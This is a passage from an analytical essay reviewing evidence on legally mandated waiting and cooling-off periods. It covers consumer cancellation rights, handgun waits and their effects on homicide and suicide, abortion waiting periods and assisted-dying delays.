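Online participants could have asked somebody for advice during the hour, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. They banned phones and conversation but let participants read or watch videos. The wait again led people to do more of the work early, an average of 33.8 tables against 29.6 without it. Both groups then answered trick questions on which people often give a quick wrong answer, and they scored almost the same, 2.00 out of 3 with the wait and 1.97 without it. The hour of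 waiting changed how people dealt with the choice they knew about but did not make them more careful in general.

The third study took place in a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The researchers gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. It was worth one bag on the first day it was valid, and one more bag for each day the customer held on to it, up to five. Some could use the coupon immediately and others had to wait a day before it became valid. Of those who could use it immediately, 25% cashed it in for a single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

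The shop result has more possible explanations than the other two. Customers who received a valid coupon could avoid a return trip by taking one bag, while those in the waiting group had to come back whatever they decided. Some may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Imas and colleagues measured customers' trust and distance from the shop, and the result was no weaker after they allowed for both. They accept, however, that they cannot fully rule out these explanations.

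The wait reduced the number of people who made the worst choice, taking one bag, but it does not seem to have increased the average amount of flour customers received. Among customers who held out beyond the first valid day, those in the waiting group cashed in 0.73 days sooner, and most of them took four bags. This seems to have offset the gain from fewer people taking one bag. On the fourth day after receiving the coupon, customers in the waiting group could get four bags and those in the other group five, so many customers may have had that same day in mind.

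Imas and his co-authors also discuss an experiment by Dai and Fishbach (2013), in which people made more patient choices after learning about the decision a month ahead. People can get advice or gather information over a month, so the experiment cannot show that thinking alone made the difference. The cause might not matter to a lawmaker, except when people are unlikely to learn anything new during the delay.

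### Cancelling a purchase or confirming it

People in these studies of patience had to make a choice at the end of the wait, whereas a consumer with a right to cancel has already chosen and doesn't have to do anything more. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison describes a study of this situation that he did with Josh Newton at Deakin University in Australia. Their online survey tested how 759 consumers responded to a cooling-off period and to an opt-in rule, under which a purchase lapses unless the buyer confirms it.

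People who were offered a cooling-off period kept their first choice, even when they considered the alternative better. Harrison attributes this to the endowment effect, a preference for leaving things as they are, and the difficulty of admitting a mistake. The result fits these explanations but does not show which matters most.

About 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. They may have forgotten until the seller reminded them, or the contact may have put them back under the pressure that the delay was meant to remove. A reminder from someone with nothing to sell would help distinguish between these explanations.

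Harrison is more worried about the pressure. He proposes that a contract signed at home should take effect only if the buyer contacts the company to confirm it between 24 and 48 hours later, and argues that this would work best if the seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime. His proposal is close to the reversed rule that Eidenmüller rejected because he expected most buyers to confirm anyway. The 30% figure suggests that quite a few would not confirm without a prompt. But some of those buyers might have wanted the product, and they would lose it because they did not confirm.

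An online survey also lacks much of what makes a doorstep sale hard to resist, including the salesperson. Harrison's earlier (2009) research on sales in people's homes is closer to those conditions. He found that people who had signed a large finance contract for rather poor educational software were very unlikely to cancel within the ten days allowed. But the research had no comparison group that had to opt in, so it doesn't show what a different rule would have achieved.

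The Deakin study also had a sponsor with an interest in the subject, the Consumer Action Law Centre, which used the results to call for an opt-in law, according to The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’*. Harrison told the newspaper that sales staff learn to use the cooling-off period as a selling point, because a customer who signs on the night rarely backs out. If so, the right to cancel may be producing some of the sales it is meant to let customers undo. The survey did not test his account of the industry's methods.

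Anne Whitehouse, head of Sales Assured, which represents doorstep sales companies, replied that high-pressure selling had largely disappeared and that an extra confirmation would hinder competition. She put complaints at "0.0004 per cent, about four in 10,000", but four in 10,000 is 0.04%, a hundred times as many. Complaints are also a poor measure of regret, because someone who never gets round to cancelling a contract may never get round to complaining about it.

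### Larger decisions and longer pressure

A €2 offer is very different from buying a gun or launching a product. Grossmann's box-opening game had much larger stakes, with players able to win up to $480, but he warns that it calls for cool calculation and may not be a good guide to decisions made in a strong emotional state. His experiment is also mainly evidence about the people who impose delays. Of the rule-makers who could make a player wait a day, 39% did so.

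The rule-makers expected waiting to make players more cautious. Those whose player had to choose at once guessed that the average player would open about 12 boxes, and those whose player had a day to think guessed about 11. The average rule-maker thought fewer than ten was right, so they saw this as an improvement. But opening 12 or 13 boxes wins the most money on average, so more caution does not always mean a better choice. Only four people went on to play the game for real, far too few to show whether the forecast was right.

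Another limit is that none of these experiments tested a delay against pressure that kept building for months. The hot state in an ultimatum game comes from one offer, and nothing renews it during the wait. Even the workers who waited several weeks were reacting to a wage they had learned about once. A company, by contrast, can come under new pressure every week as a rival makes progress.

None of these experiments tested group decisions either. Oechssler and his co-authors mention earlier evidence that groups accept unequal offers more readily than individuals do. If groups are calmer from the start, there is less anger for a delay to reduce. But the members of a board or management team may all face the same deadline and have a financial stake in the same launch, and waiting changes neither. An experiment would have to give whole teams a deadline, a rival and a rule they were tempted to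 break, and then make only some of the teams wait.

An experiment on delay rules in organisations would also have to repeat the wait. Imas and his co-authors leave open how long a wait needs to be, whether people should be told to use it for thinking, and whether it loses its effect with repetition. A person may buy a house only a few times in a lifetime, but an organisation with a standing delay rule could go through the same wait several times a year, and its members might come to treat it as a formality.

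## How often consumers use the right to cancel

Consumers have had a legal right to cancel some purchases within a few days since the 1960s, and most evidence on real buyers suggests that few of them use it. That could mean that the right doesn't help them, or that it has made sellers behave well enough that hardly anyone needs it.

### The rules today

The American rule gives buyers three business days from the sale. Australian law allows ten business days for unsolicited sales, such as those at the door or by phone. The European Union allows 14 calendar days, which for goods start when the buyer receives them. According to *Cooling-Off Period*, a guide from ECC-Net, the EU's network of consumer advice centres, the European right covers purchases online and by phone, as well as sales of €50 or more at the door, in the street or at a sales party. It does not cover purchases in shops, or things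 like a tailored suit or a hotel room for a particular night.

Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to let EU consumers withdraw on the same website or app where they bought. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* says the aim is to make withdrawing as easy as buying. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) says that sellers had often hidden the right behind opaque forms. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* explains that the withdrawal button starts a two-step process. An article on the legal news site Mondaq says the requirement also applies to sellers outside the EU, but not to contracts agreed in person or by phone. Doorstep buyers therefore still have to tell the seller some other way, such as by letter or email.

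### What American sellers reported

In 2010 Jeff Sovern, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, studied how often American buyers cancel. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, his research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses that seemed likely to be subject to a three-day rule. Only 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer questions, of which 175 were home improvement contractors and 25 were gyms. Sovern wanted to include pure door-to-door sellers, but few were left.

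Of the 200 businesses, 155 said they gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel, and together they had given out at least 162,546 notices. When the callers asked how many buyers cancelled within three days, 35% of these sellers said that none ever had, and another 29% said fewer than 1%. A further 8% said between 1% and 2%, and 10% gave vague answers such as "very few". Only 3% said that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled. By comparison, American shops took back goods worth 8.77% of their sales in 2012, although that figure includes unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns.

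The sellers who agreed to talk may have been more scrupulous than the rest. Fourteen of them mentioned, without prompting, that other firms used high-pressure tactics or that customers had complained about them. The sellers also answered from memory, and a small firm's answer of "never" is weak evidence about the cancellation rate. If 1% of buyers cancel, a contractor who has had 50 customers has a 60% chance of never having had a cancellation.

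Sovern also compared sellers who told customers about the right with sellers who only gave them the written notice.

| Share of buyers who cancelled | Sellers who gave only written notice (51) | Sellers who also told buyers (106) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 27% |
| Less than 1%, including none | 80% | 57% |
| 1% or more | 20% | 43% |

The difference was statistically significant, but part of it depends on how Sovern treated the vague answers. He counted eleven answers such as "very few" as 1% to 5%, and all eleven came from sellers who told buyers about the right. If those sellers meant less than 1%, the 43% in the table falls to about 33%. The wide gap in the top row does not depend on this choice.

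Spoken notice may not have caused the cancellations. Some states require it, but many sellers chose whether to give it, and those who did may differ in other ways, such as having more customers or being more candid about cancellations. Still, a spoken reminder could plausibly lead to more cancellations, because many people do not read contracts, and hearing about the right from the seller may make it feel acceptable to use. At least one seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Even among the sellers who told buyers about the right, only 14% reported that 5% or more cancelled.

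### Earlier American studies

Older studies found much the same. In 1969 the *Yale Law Journal* published a survey of dealers in Connecticut, where buyers then had one day to cancel. Only seven dealers said any customer had used the right, and just two of those reported more than three cancellations. The researchers thought one day was too short, because most buyers reconsider only when the goods arrive, but they doubted that three days would make much difference.

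The FTC paid for two surveys of its own rule, both published in 1981. In one, which covered more than 1,400 consumers, nobody who had bought something covered by the rule reported using it to cancel. Ignorance does not seem to be the main reason, since 80% of buyers said the seller had told them about the right before they agreed to buy. Few buyers were dissatisfied before the three-day cancellation period ended. Only 28 counted as dissatisfied at all, and just seven of them had felt that way before the goods arrived, which for 82% of buyers was after the three days had passed. Under the European rule, the 14-day period starts when the goods arrive.

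Most of the 28 dissatisfied buyers did nothing. The most common reason was that they were not dissatisfied enough, but about a quarter thought complaining would do no good, and about a quarter did not want to offend the salesperson. A right to cancel is a weak remedy for people who bought out of politeness if cancelling also feels rude to them.

The other 1981 survey interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies. Customers cancelled 0.3% of all contracts within three days, whether or not they used the FTC's rule, according to the 100 executives who answered a question about cancellations. The true figure may differ, because 35% of the executives either did not know whether their company had had any cancellations or said that distributors handled them. Forty-seven executives reported cancellations, and seven of those put their company's rate at 20% or more. An industry average can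 therefore hide the few sellers the rule was meant for, whose customers often regret buying.

### Buyers in Victoria

People in the Australian state of Victoria seem to have cancelled far more often. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reports on a mid-2008 phone survey of 1,500 consumers. About 43% of Victorians had made a purchase that came with a right to cancel in the previous two years, and 8% of all Victorians had used the right, which is nearly one in five of those who had it.

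The Victorian figure counts people over two years, while the American figures count sales, so a Victorian who signed five contracts and cancelled one is counted as having cancelled. It also relies on people's memory. Initially, 19% of Victorians said they had used the right, but the researchers excluded more than half of them because their purchase or its timing did not fit the rules.

The kind of purchase probably explains much of the rest of the difference. Of the 133 people who had cancelled, 59% had cancelled a gas or electricity contract, which a household can sign on the doorstep in minutes. None had cancelled a building contract. Victorian builders said customers spend 12 to 15 weeks on quotes, soil tests and drawings before they sign, and that 20% to 25% pull out during that time. The five-day right to cancel begins after that, when the doubtful customers have already gone. Most of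 the businesses in Sovern's survey were home improvement contractors, so he may have surveyed a trade where customers rarely need to cancel. However, these contractors' jobs may often have been smaller and quicker to agree, and Consumer Affairs Victoria did not study small building jobs.

The length of the period may matter too. Just over half of the Victorians who cancelled took more than three days after signing to do so. Victorian law gave them ten days for doorstep and telephone sales. With a three-day limit, some of them might have cancelled sooner, but others would probably have missed the deadline.

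When interviewers asked buyers why they had cancelled, 53% said the deal was of no benefit or they had a better one. Another 35% said the seller had misled them or described the product badly, and only 12% mentioned pressure. People may prefer to say they found a better deal than to admit they gave in to a salesperson. But if the answers are accurate, they suggest that these buyers used the cooling-off period mostly to check facts, and that the right to cancel is valuable even to people who were calm when they signed.

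A third of people who had bought something with a right to cancel did not know about the right at the time, so they could not have used it. Of those who did cancel, 71% had learned of the right from the salesperson and 28% from the contract, which fits Sovern's finding about spoken notice. A quarter of all Victorians said they would feel uncomfortable cancelling.

### Coats ordered on cold days

Surveys like these can't show whether buyers were in a hot state when they signed, because people don't report their own moods reliably. With catalogue orders, researchers can instead compare the recorded weather on the day a coat was ordered with whether the buyer returned it, without relying on the buyer's explanation.

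*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) studied orders of cold-weather items. Shoppers with projection bias would overestimate on a freezing day how much they would want a warm coat later, and some would change their minds once it arrived. As predicted, when the temperature on the order day was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95%. If 100 of every 1,000 buyers would return a coat ordered on a milder day, about 104 would return one ordered on the colder day.

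Returns are better evidence than sales here. People have a good reason to buy more coats in cold weather, because they notice then that the old one has worn out, but that gives them no reason to return more of them. Some buyers may have wanted the coat for a single cold spell that ended before it arrived, although a buyer with a good sense of the weather would have allowed for that.

The effect is small, but cold weather influences buyers much less than a salesperson who will not leave does. The estimate also leaves out buyers who regretted the coat but kept it. So people do make hot-state purchases outside the laboratory, and some reverse them when returning goods is routine.

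### How sellers respond

Some sellers use the right to cancel to persuade people to buy, as Harrison also heard in his research on doorstep selling. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought that people were more willing to buy because they could cancel. An agency that finds partners for single people told the Victorian researchers that the right "definitely helps them commit". Using the right this way can also increase cancellations. A telecommunications company in the Victorian study found that 20% of its customers cancelled when its sales teams used the right as a selling point. The rate fell to 5% after the company told the teams to stop.

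Other sellers try to discourage customers from cancelling. One introduction agent said that about three clients a month tried to cancel, but only one in three went through with it after a conversation. Another charged a $1,000 joining fee and had hesitant clients sign a request to start work at once, so that cancelling would cost them more. A telemarketer insisted that customers could not cancel until the paperwork arrived in the post.

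Used-car dealers could ask buyers to waive the three-day cooling-off period if they wanted the car sooner. Some dealers used waivers in 30% to 40% of sales. Buyers usually learned of the waiver only when they came to collect the car, and most signed so they could drive it home. Victoria required house buyers to take legal advice before waiving their right to cancel, which made it harder for sellers to slip the waiver in with the other papers.

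Sellers can also switch to sales methods that the law does not cover. One Victorian company sold "wealth education" courses for $3,000 to $6,000 at seminars, where customers had no right to cancel unless the company had provided their transport. Its contracts sometimes included a money-back guarantee in small print. The company publicised the guarantee only once, and about 70% of buyers then asked for a refund. This is one company's account, but it is the clearest sign in these studies that many people will cancel after a high-pressure sale if they know they can.

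The right to cancel can even help a seller in a dispute. Sovern describes how the lender First Alliance defended its conduct in the press by pointing out that a borrower suing it had had two opportunities to cancel.

### What cancellations cost

When American lawmakers first proposed these rules, sellers warned that the rules would destroy the industry. In Sovern's survey, 65% of the sellers who answered said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing, and another 18% said it had cost them very little. In 1981, about half of the executives had reported some costs, including lost commissions, printing and extra staff. When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, the only merchant to object was a seller of fresh fish. It complained that weeks would pass before it could collect a cancelled order, and the customer would have had the fish for free.

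Cooling-off periods cost sellers little partly because few consumers cancel. If more did, costs would rise and sellers would probably pass them on in higher prices, as Eidenmüller warned. Many traders in Victoria already waited for the period to end before installing anything, so even customers with no doubts had to wait. Estate agents complained that experienced buyers signed contracts for several properties at once and used the three days to choose between them. A house "sold" on a Friday could be off the market until the following Thursday.

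Under European law, the seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays to send the goods back, provided the seller said so before the order. Consumer Affairs Victoria recommends a cancellation fee that is small compared with the price and does not fully cover the seller's costs. A large fee would discourage people from cancelling, and a seller who got all its costs back would have no reason to stop pressuring people. Many Victorian traders did not collect the fees they could have charged, because the paperwork cost more than the fee.

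### Useless, or a deterrent?

Sovern finds it implausible that cooling-off rules deter so much pressure selling that few consumers need to cancel. He argues that unscrupulous sellers are unlikely to fear cancellation when it rarely happens. If he is right, the rules may do harm by leading lawmakers to think they have dealt with pressure selling.

But his argument overlooks how many people would cancel if a seller did use pressure, which determines whether pressure is profitable. Suppose a company earns $300 on each completed sale and loses $100 on each cancelled one. With an ordinary pitch it makes 20 sales in 100 visits, and 2% of buyers cancel, so it earns $5,840. With a high-pressure pitch it makes 30 sales and would earn $9,000 if nobody cancelled, but each percentage point of cancellations reduces that by $120. Pressure is therefore more profitable unless more than about 26% of those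 buyers cancel. At a rate like the seminar company's 70%, the high-pressure pitch would earn only $600, so sellers would avoid it, and an observer would see only honest sellers and very few cancellations.

But the right to cancel deters high-pressure selling only if pressured buyers know about it and feel able to use it. Harrison's buyers of educational software rarely cancelled, and at that rate high-pressure selling would be profitable. The right probably deters some sellers, especially where buyers are clearly told about it, and has little effect on the rest.

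Low use could also mean there was never much of a problem. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that the FTC's rule addressed "nonexistent problems". The 1981 survey of executives gives his argument some support. Of the 53 who knew their company's practice before the rule took effect, 81% said their company had already let customers cancel, and most of those companies had allowed more than three days. But those answers came from the industry itself, and companies that relied on high-pressure sales may not have been in the sample.

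The direct evidence on deterrence is poor. Before the FTC adopted its rule, officials and consumer groups in several states told it that complaints about doorstep selling had almost stopped after those states passed cooling-off laws. But Michigan's consumer council reported 68 complaints in a year under that state's cooling-off law, and only seven of the people who complained had tried to cancel within three business days. In the 1981 consumer survey, in states with a right to cancel telephone sales, 77% of people who had bought by phone were very satisfied, compared with 70% in states without the right. The samples were small, and people in the states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it, so the difference is hard to attribute to the law.

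Researchers cannot tell from the number of cancellations whether the right works, because an honest market and a market full of trapped buyers can produce the same number. They would have to ask people who did not cancel whether they wished they had, both before and after a new law, in places that adopted it and places that did not. If the right deters pressure, regret and complaints should fall after the law even though few people cancel. If it is useless, they should stay the same. If there was little pressure to begin with, regret should be low from the start. Tracking whether sellers move into exempt channels, as the seminar company did, would also help, since sellers would have no reason to avoid a right that cost them nothing.

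The EU's withdrawal button makes part of this comparison possible. Contracts made online and by phone carry the same 14-day right to withdraw, but only online contracts have had the button since June 2026. If withdrawals rise online and stay level for phone sales, the effort of withdrawing or ignorance of the right had been keeping people in contracts they did not want. If nothing changes, most online buyers were probably content, or had grown too attached to their purchases for the button to matter. Interviews with buyers who kept their purchases could help show which explanation is right.

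## What waiting-period laws changed: guns, abortion, assisted dying and divorce

Economists have made comparisons like the one between online and phone sales for several legally required waiting periods. Because some places adopted these waits later than others or not at all, economists can estimate what the waits changed.

### How researchers compare before and after

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose two states each have 10 gun deaths a year per 100,000 people. State A then makes gun buyers wait a week, and State B does not. Five years later, the rate is 8 in State A and 9 in State B. State B's rate fell by 1 without a wait, so State A's would probably have fallen by about 1 anyway. The estimated effect of the wait is therefore 1 fewer death per 100,000, or 11% of the 9 that State A would otherwise have had. With a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole fall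 of 2 would be attributed to the wait.

The two states can start at different rates. If State B's rate had fallen from 15 to 14, the estimate would still be 1 death. Lasting differences between the states, such as how many households own guns, therefore do not bias the estimate. But the estimate is valid only if the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the rates moved together in the years before the law.

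Several things would make the estimate wrong. State A's rate may already have been falling faster than State B's. Its legislature may have acted after an unusually bad year, and a better one would probably have followed anyway. The state may also have hired more police at the same time. If residents of State A can buy guns in State B, the estimate will understate the effect of a wait that covered both states. Researchers can catch some of these problems by checking an outcome the law should not affect, such as killings with knives. If those also fell by 11% in State A, the wait for guns was probably not the cause.

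### Guns and homicide

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, applied this method to every change in American handgun waits from 1970 to 2014. The waits typically lasted between two and seven days. With many states and years, the comparison becomes an equation:

r(s, t) = α(s) + λ(t) + β·W(s, t) + γ·B(s, t) + δ·X(s, t) + error

Here r(s, t) is the logarithm of the death rate in state s and year t. The term α(s) accounts for permanent differences between states, and λ(t) accounts for nationwide changes in each year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 if it did not, B does the same for background checks, and X covers factors such as income, poverty and the age of the population. The coefficient β measures the effect of the waiting period. For gun homicides it was −0.186, a fall of 17%, with a margin of error from about 5% to about 28%.

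Killings without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that would-be killers did not switch to other weapons and that the fall was not part of a general decline in violence.

States may adopt a wait when other things are changing too, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The federal Brady Act allowed a second test because it imposed a wait on states that had not chosen one. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required five days between buying a handgun from a dealer and receiving it, so that local police could check the buyer's background. Only 19 states got a new wait, since the others already had one or could check buyers instantly. Gun homicides again fell by about 17% where the wait was new.

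This second result is less solid than it looks. The Brady Act introduced background checks along with the wait, and the estimate depends on how the model separates their effects. Without controls for background checks or anything else, the estimated fall in gun homicides is about 10%, which chance could easily explain. The second test is also not independent of the first, because the longer study includes the same changes in the law. An earlier study of the Brady Act, by Ludwig and Cook (2000), found no significant fall in homicides. Luca and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors in the earlier list of affected states. Alabama and Pennsylvania, for example, already had a two-day wait when the Act took effect.

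Griffin Edwards and three co-authors studied the years from 1990 to 2013 and disagreed with Luca's team about homicide. The University of Alabama at Birmingham summarises their finding as a substantial fall in gun suicides but none in homicides. The two teams covered different years, and killings fell sharply in much of America during the 1990s for reasons that varied from place to place. Luca and his co-authors accept that they could not control for everything, and mention policing, drug use and lead exposure.

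A 17% fall is also a lot to expect from a delay of a few days. It would mean about one gun killing in six depended on somebody getting a handgun quickly, although many killers use guns they have owned for years or did not buy from a dealer. Koenig and Schindler found a smaller, more plausible effect in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*. They studied the rush to buy guns that began in late 2012, after Barack Obama's re-election and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Handgun sales rose less in states with a delay, and homicide rates there were about 3% lower over the same months than in states without one.

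Their evidence comes closer to showing why a wait might work. If everyone who wanted a gun had a settled reason for it, a few days' delay should barely have reduced sales. But the second trip to the shop may also have put people off. Matthew Makarios, who has researched waiting periods at the University of Northern Iowa, made a similar point about the 17% estimate, telling HealthDay that the study was rigorous but showed only that crime dropped after the laws, not why.

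Opponents of gun waits argue that they endanger people who need protection at once, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened her. Such deaths would appear in the homicide figures, and neither Luca's team nor Edwards's found a rise. But a larger fall in homicides could still mask a few such deaths, and the figures don't count people who survived but spent the week in fear.

### Guns and suicide

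The evidence on suicide is more consistent. A suicidal crisis is a hot state that can pass quickly, and suicide attempts with a gun are usually fatal, so a delay of a few days could save the life of someone who does not already own one.

The size of the effect is still uncertain. In the long study by Luca and his co-authors, gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%. But when they allowed each state its own trend and controlled for economic and demographic changes, the fall shrank to about 1%, indistinguishable from zero. In some versions of the analysis, suicides by other means rose. Their homicide result held under the same checks, so they were more confident about homicide than about suicide, the reverse of what Edwards and his co-authors concluded.

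Later studies mostly support an effect on suicide. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, as one would expect if people near the border can buy a gun on the other side. This suggests a state's waiting period prevents fewer deaths than a national one would.

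In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a larger effect. Gun suicides fell by 12% after states adopted waiting periods and rose by 4.5% after states repealed them. They estimate that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year.

Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with these. They report a fall of 14.4 gun suicides per 100,000 among white people, but of only 0.92 in the population as a whole. White people made up most of the population, so a fall that large among them should have lowered the overall rate by several times 0.92, unless gun suicides rose enormously among everyone else. Repeal also seemed to raise suicides *without* guns by 12.6%, more than it raised gun suicides. It is not obvious how a wait for guns would prevent other kinds of suicide, so something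 else was probably changing in the states that repealed their waits. The 12% is therefore better read as further evidence that gun suicides fall when buyers have to wait than as a reliable estimate of the size of the fall.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) modelled six kinds of gun law together and found that the effects of individual laws were mostly small and very uncertain. States often pass several gun laws within a few years, which makes it hard to tell which law caused a change.

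The research organisation RAND has reviewed the evidence on gun laws for a decade, and the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review draws on 207 studies of 18 kinds of law, up from 67 studies in the first (RAND 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano 2026) reports that RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. It is odd that the evidence is stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, since a waiting period can only work through guns. But the grades describe how far the studies agree, not how large the effect is, and different studies measure different outcomes.

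The courts have not settled whether gun waiting periods are constitutional. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to Maine's 72-hour wait, according to *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law* by the gun-rights journalist Cam Edwards (2026). A month later a federal court halted New Mexico's seven-day wait, as Edwards reported in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (2026).

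All these studies measure success by the number of deaths. If a suicidal man does not buy a gun because he would have to make the hour's drive to the shop twice, the wait has saved his life just as it would have if he had reconsidered. Why people give up matters much more when the law is meant to improve a decision that is theirs to make.

### Abortion

Many American states have required a wait, usually of 24 hours, between counselling and an abortion. Supporters say the wait lets a woman reconsider. On this *reflection* account, fewer women have abortions because some change their minds. On the *burden* account, fewer have them because some who still want an abortion cannot manage the extra travel, time off work or expense.

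Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, separated the effect of the delay from the effect of an extra trip by comparing two kinds of abortion waiting-period law. Both gave women at least a day to think after counselling. Some states let women receive the counselling by phone, online or by post, so they needed only one trip to the clinic, while others required it in person, which meant two trips.

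A comparison of changes across states from 1992 to 2018 found that waiting periods had little effect on abortions or births when they required only one trip to the clinic. Those that required two trips reduced the abortion rate by 8.9% and raised births by 1.5%. They also increased the share of abortions in the second trimester by 19.1%, which would raise the average share from 11.6% to nearly 14%.

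The rise in births is small in percentage terms only because births are far more common than abortions. At average rates, the estimates come to about 1.2 fewer abortions and nearly one more birth a year for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. Most of the pregnancies that would have been aborted therefore ended in births, so avoided pregnancies probably explain little of the fall in abortions.

Myers favours the burden account mainly because the two kinds of wait had different effects, whereas time to think should work equally well after one trip or two. The comparison is imperfect because a face-to-face conversation may be more persuasive than a leaflet or a phone call. The length of the wait sometimes changed too. For example, when Arkansas replaced its 2001 one-trip rule with a two-trip rule in 2015, it also made women wait longer.

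Myers therefore looked at where births rose most. Among women under 30, two-trip waits raised births by 2.3% in the quarter of counties closest to a clinic, and by 7.8% in the quarter farthest away. The increase was 1.6% in the least poor counties and 4.5% in the poorest. She argues that if women were changing their minds, births should have risen more where people were better off, because they could more easily afford a child.

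This last step is open to question, because women in poor or remote places may already have had more doubts, or families and neighbours more opposed to abortion, and a wait would then change more minds there. But that explanation would have to account for why doubts became more common farther from the clinic and why one-trip waits showed no such pattern, and the cost of travel explains both more simply.

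Surveys support this. In research that Myers cites, about 90% of women were confident of their decision when they first contacted a clinic. In a study of 500 women in Utah, fewer than 5% said the counselling visit and the wait had made them less certain, and most of those had been conflicted when they arrived. The surveys could not include women who never reached a clinic, who may have been less certain or had less money.

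From 2015, women seeking an abortion in Tennessee had to see a doctor in person and then wait at least 48 hours. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, estimated that the law raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 48% to 73%. Their estimates also suggested a fall in the total number of abortions, but were too imprecise to confirm it.

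They calculated that the extra appointment added $25 to $70 in fees, and up to $256 once they included travel, childcare and lost wages. If a clinic had few appointments, the legal minimum of 48 hours might become a much longer wait. A delay of five weeks could add $575 in fees alone, because later abortions need different procedures that fewer clinics offer. In the worst case, the total came to more than $900. Women with the least money are the most likely to face a long delay, since they need time to raise the fee.

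Supporters of these laws have several replies. When the Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in 1992, it reasoned that the wait made a well-considered decision more likely, and it considered the burden small. Governor Mary Fallin of Oklahoma said a longer wait would help women get information before making a decision "they can't take back". On this view, the wait may be justified even if few women reconsider, because the others can still have an abortion afterwards. Some supporters also see fewer abortions as a goal in itself. South Dakota's governor, Dennis Daugaard, said this was the goal of his state's three-day wait, which he hoped would encourage women to consider alternatives.

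Myers's results weaken the claim that the burden is small, since about one in eleven women who would otherwise have had an abortion did not have one. Some of those women may have reconsidered. But a state that wanted only to give women time to think could have required a wait of the same length with only one trip. If the purpose is to reduce abortions by any lawful means, the burden is part of how the law works, and calling the law a cooling-off period is misleading.

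These estimates also reflect the law before 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Tennessee, Arkansas and several other states with waiting periods have since banned most abortions.

### Assisted dying

The study of cancer patients that Loewenstein and colleagues cite found that the will to live can change greatly within hours. Because death is also irreversible, assisted dying laws have one of the best reasons for a delay. But many applicants are already close to death and may die during a two-week wait.

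Oregon's law, in force since 1997, requires patients to wait 15 days between their first and second spoken requests for lethal medication. Since 2020, it has exempted patients whom a doctor does not expect to live that long. The state health authority's annual reports show that 75 of the 370 people who received prescriptions in 2020, or 20%, used the exemption. By 2022, the share was about a quarter.

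Unlike the waiver that used-car dealers in Victoria put in front of their customers, this one requires a doctor to confirm a medical fact that has nothing to do with how much the patient wants to die, so being in a hurry is not enough. Patients with more time left still have to wait, and they are also the most likely to benefit from waiting.

California originally copied Oregon's 15-day wait, but in 2022 it cut the wait to 48 hours for everybody. Campaigners had cited records from the health provider Kaiser Permanente, which they said showed that about a third of patients who requested an assisted death died before completing the process.

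In California, the number of people who received prescriptions rose from 772 in 2021 to 1,270 in 2022, an increase of 65%, according to state figures. In Oregon, where the wait did not change that year, the number rose from 383 to 431, or about 13%. If California's number had grown at Oregon's rate, it would have reached about 870, so the change in the law may account for the other 400. This is a rough estimate, because one other state is a weak comparison and California simplified other parts of the process at the same time.

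The extra patients could be people who would previously have died during the 15 days, or people who would have changed their minds. The second explanation is less likely to account for most of them, because the share of prescription recipients who took the drug and died rose from about 63% in 2021 to about 67% in 2022. If the shorter wait had mostly added people who would have changed their minds, a larger share of prescriptions should have gone unused.

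Canada first required ten days between a signed request and an assisted death, unless the patient was about to die or lose the ability to consent. In 2021 it abolished this wait for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable and set a minimum of 90 days for assessing everyone else, who might otherwise live for years. The delay therefore now depends on how much life the patient would lose and how long they can wait.

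Health Canada's first annual report recorded 7,336 written requests for assisted death in 2019. Of the people who made them, 1,113 (15%) died of other causes before they could have an assisted death, and 263 (4%) withdrew their request. The ten-day wait doesn't account for all of these deaths and withdrawals, since arranging two medical assessments also takes time.

The figures for 2023 suggest that the assessments mattered more than the legal wait. Of 19,660 people who made requests, 2,906 (again 15%) died before they could have an assisted death, although most applicants no longer had to wait ten days. Another 496 (3%) withdrew. If the ten-day rule had been the main reason people died first, the share who did so should have fallen noticeably after its repeal. The two years are not strictly comparable, however, because Health Canada had begun counting spoken requests by 2023.

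### Divorce

Unlike an assisted death, a divorce can be delayed without defeating its purpose, and the couple can remarry afterwards. But the delay affects two people, who may disagree.

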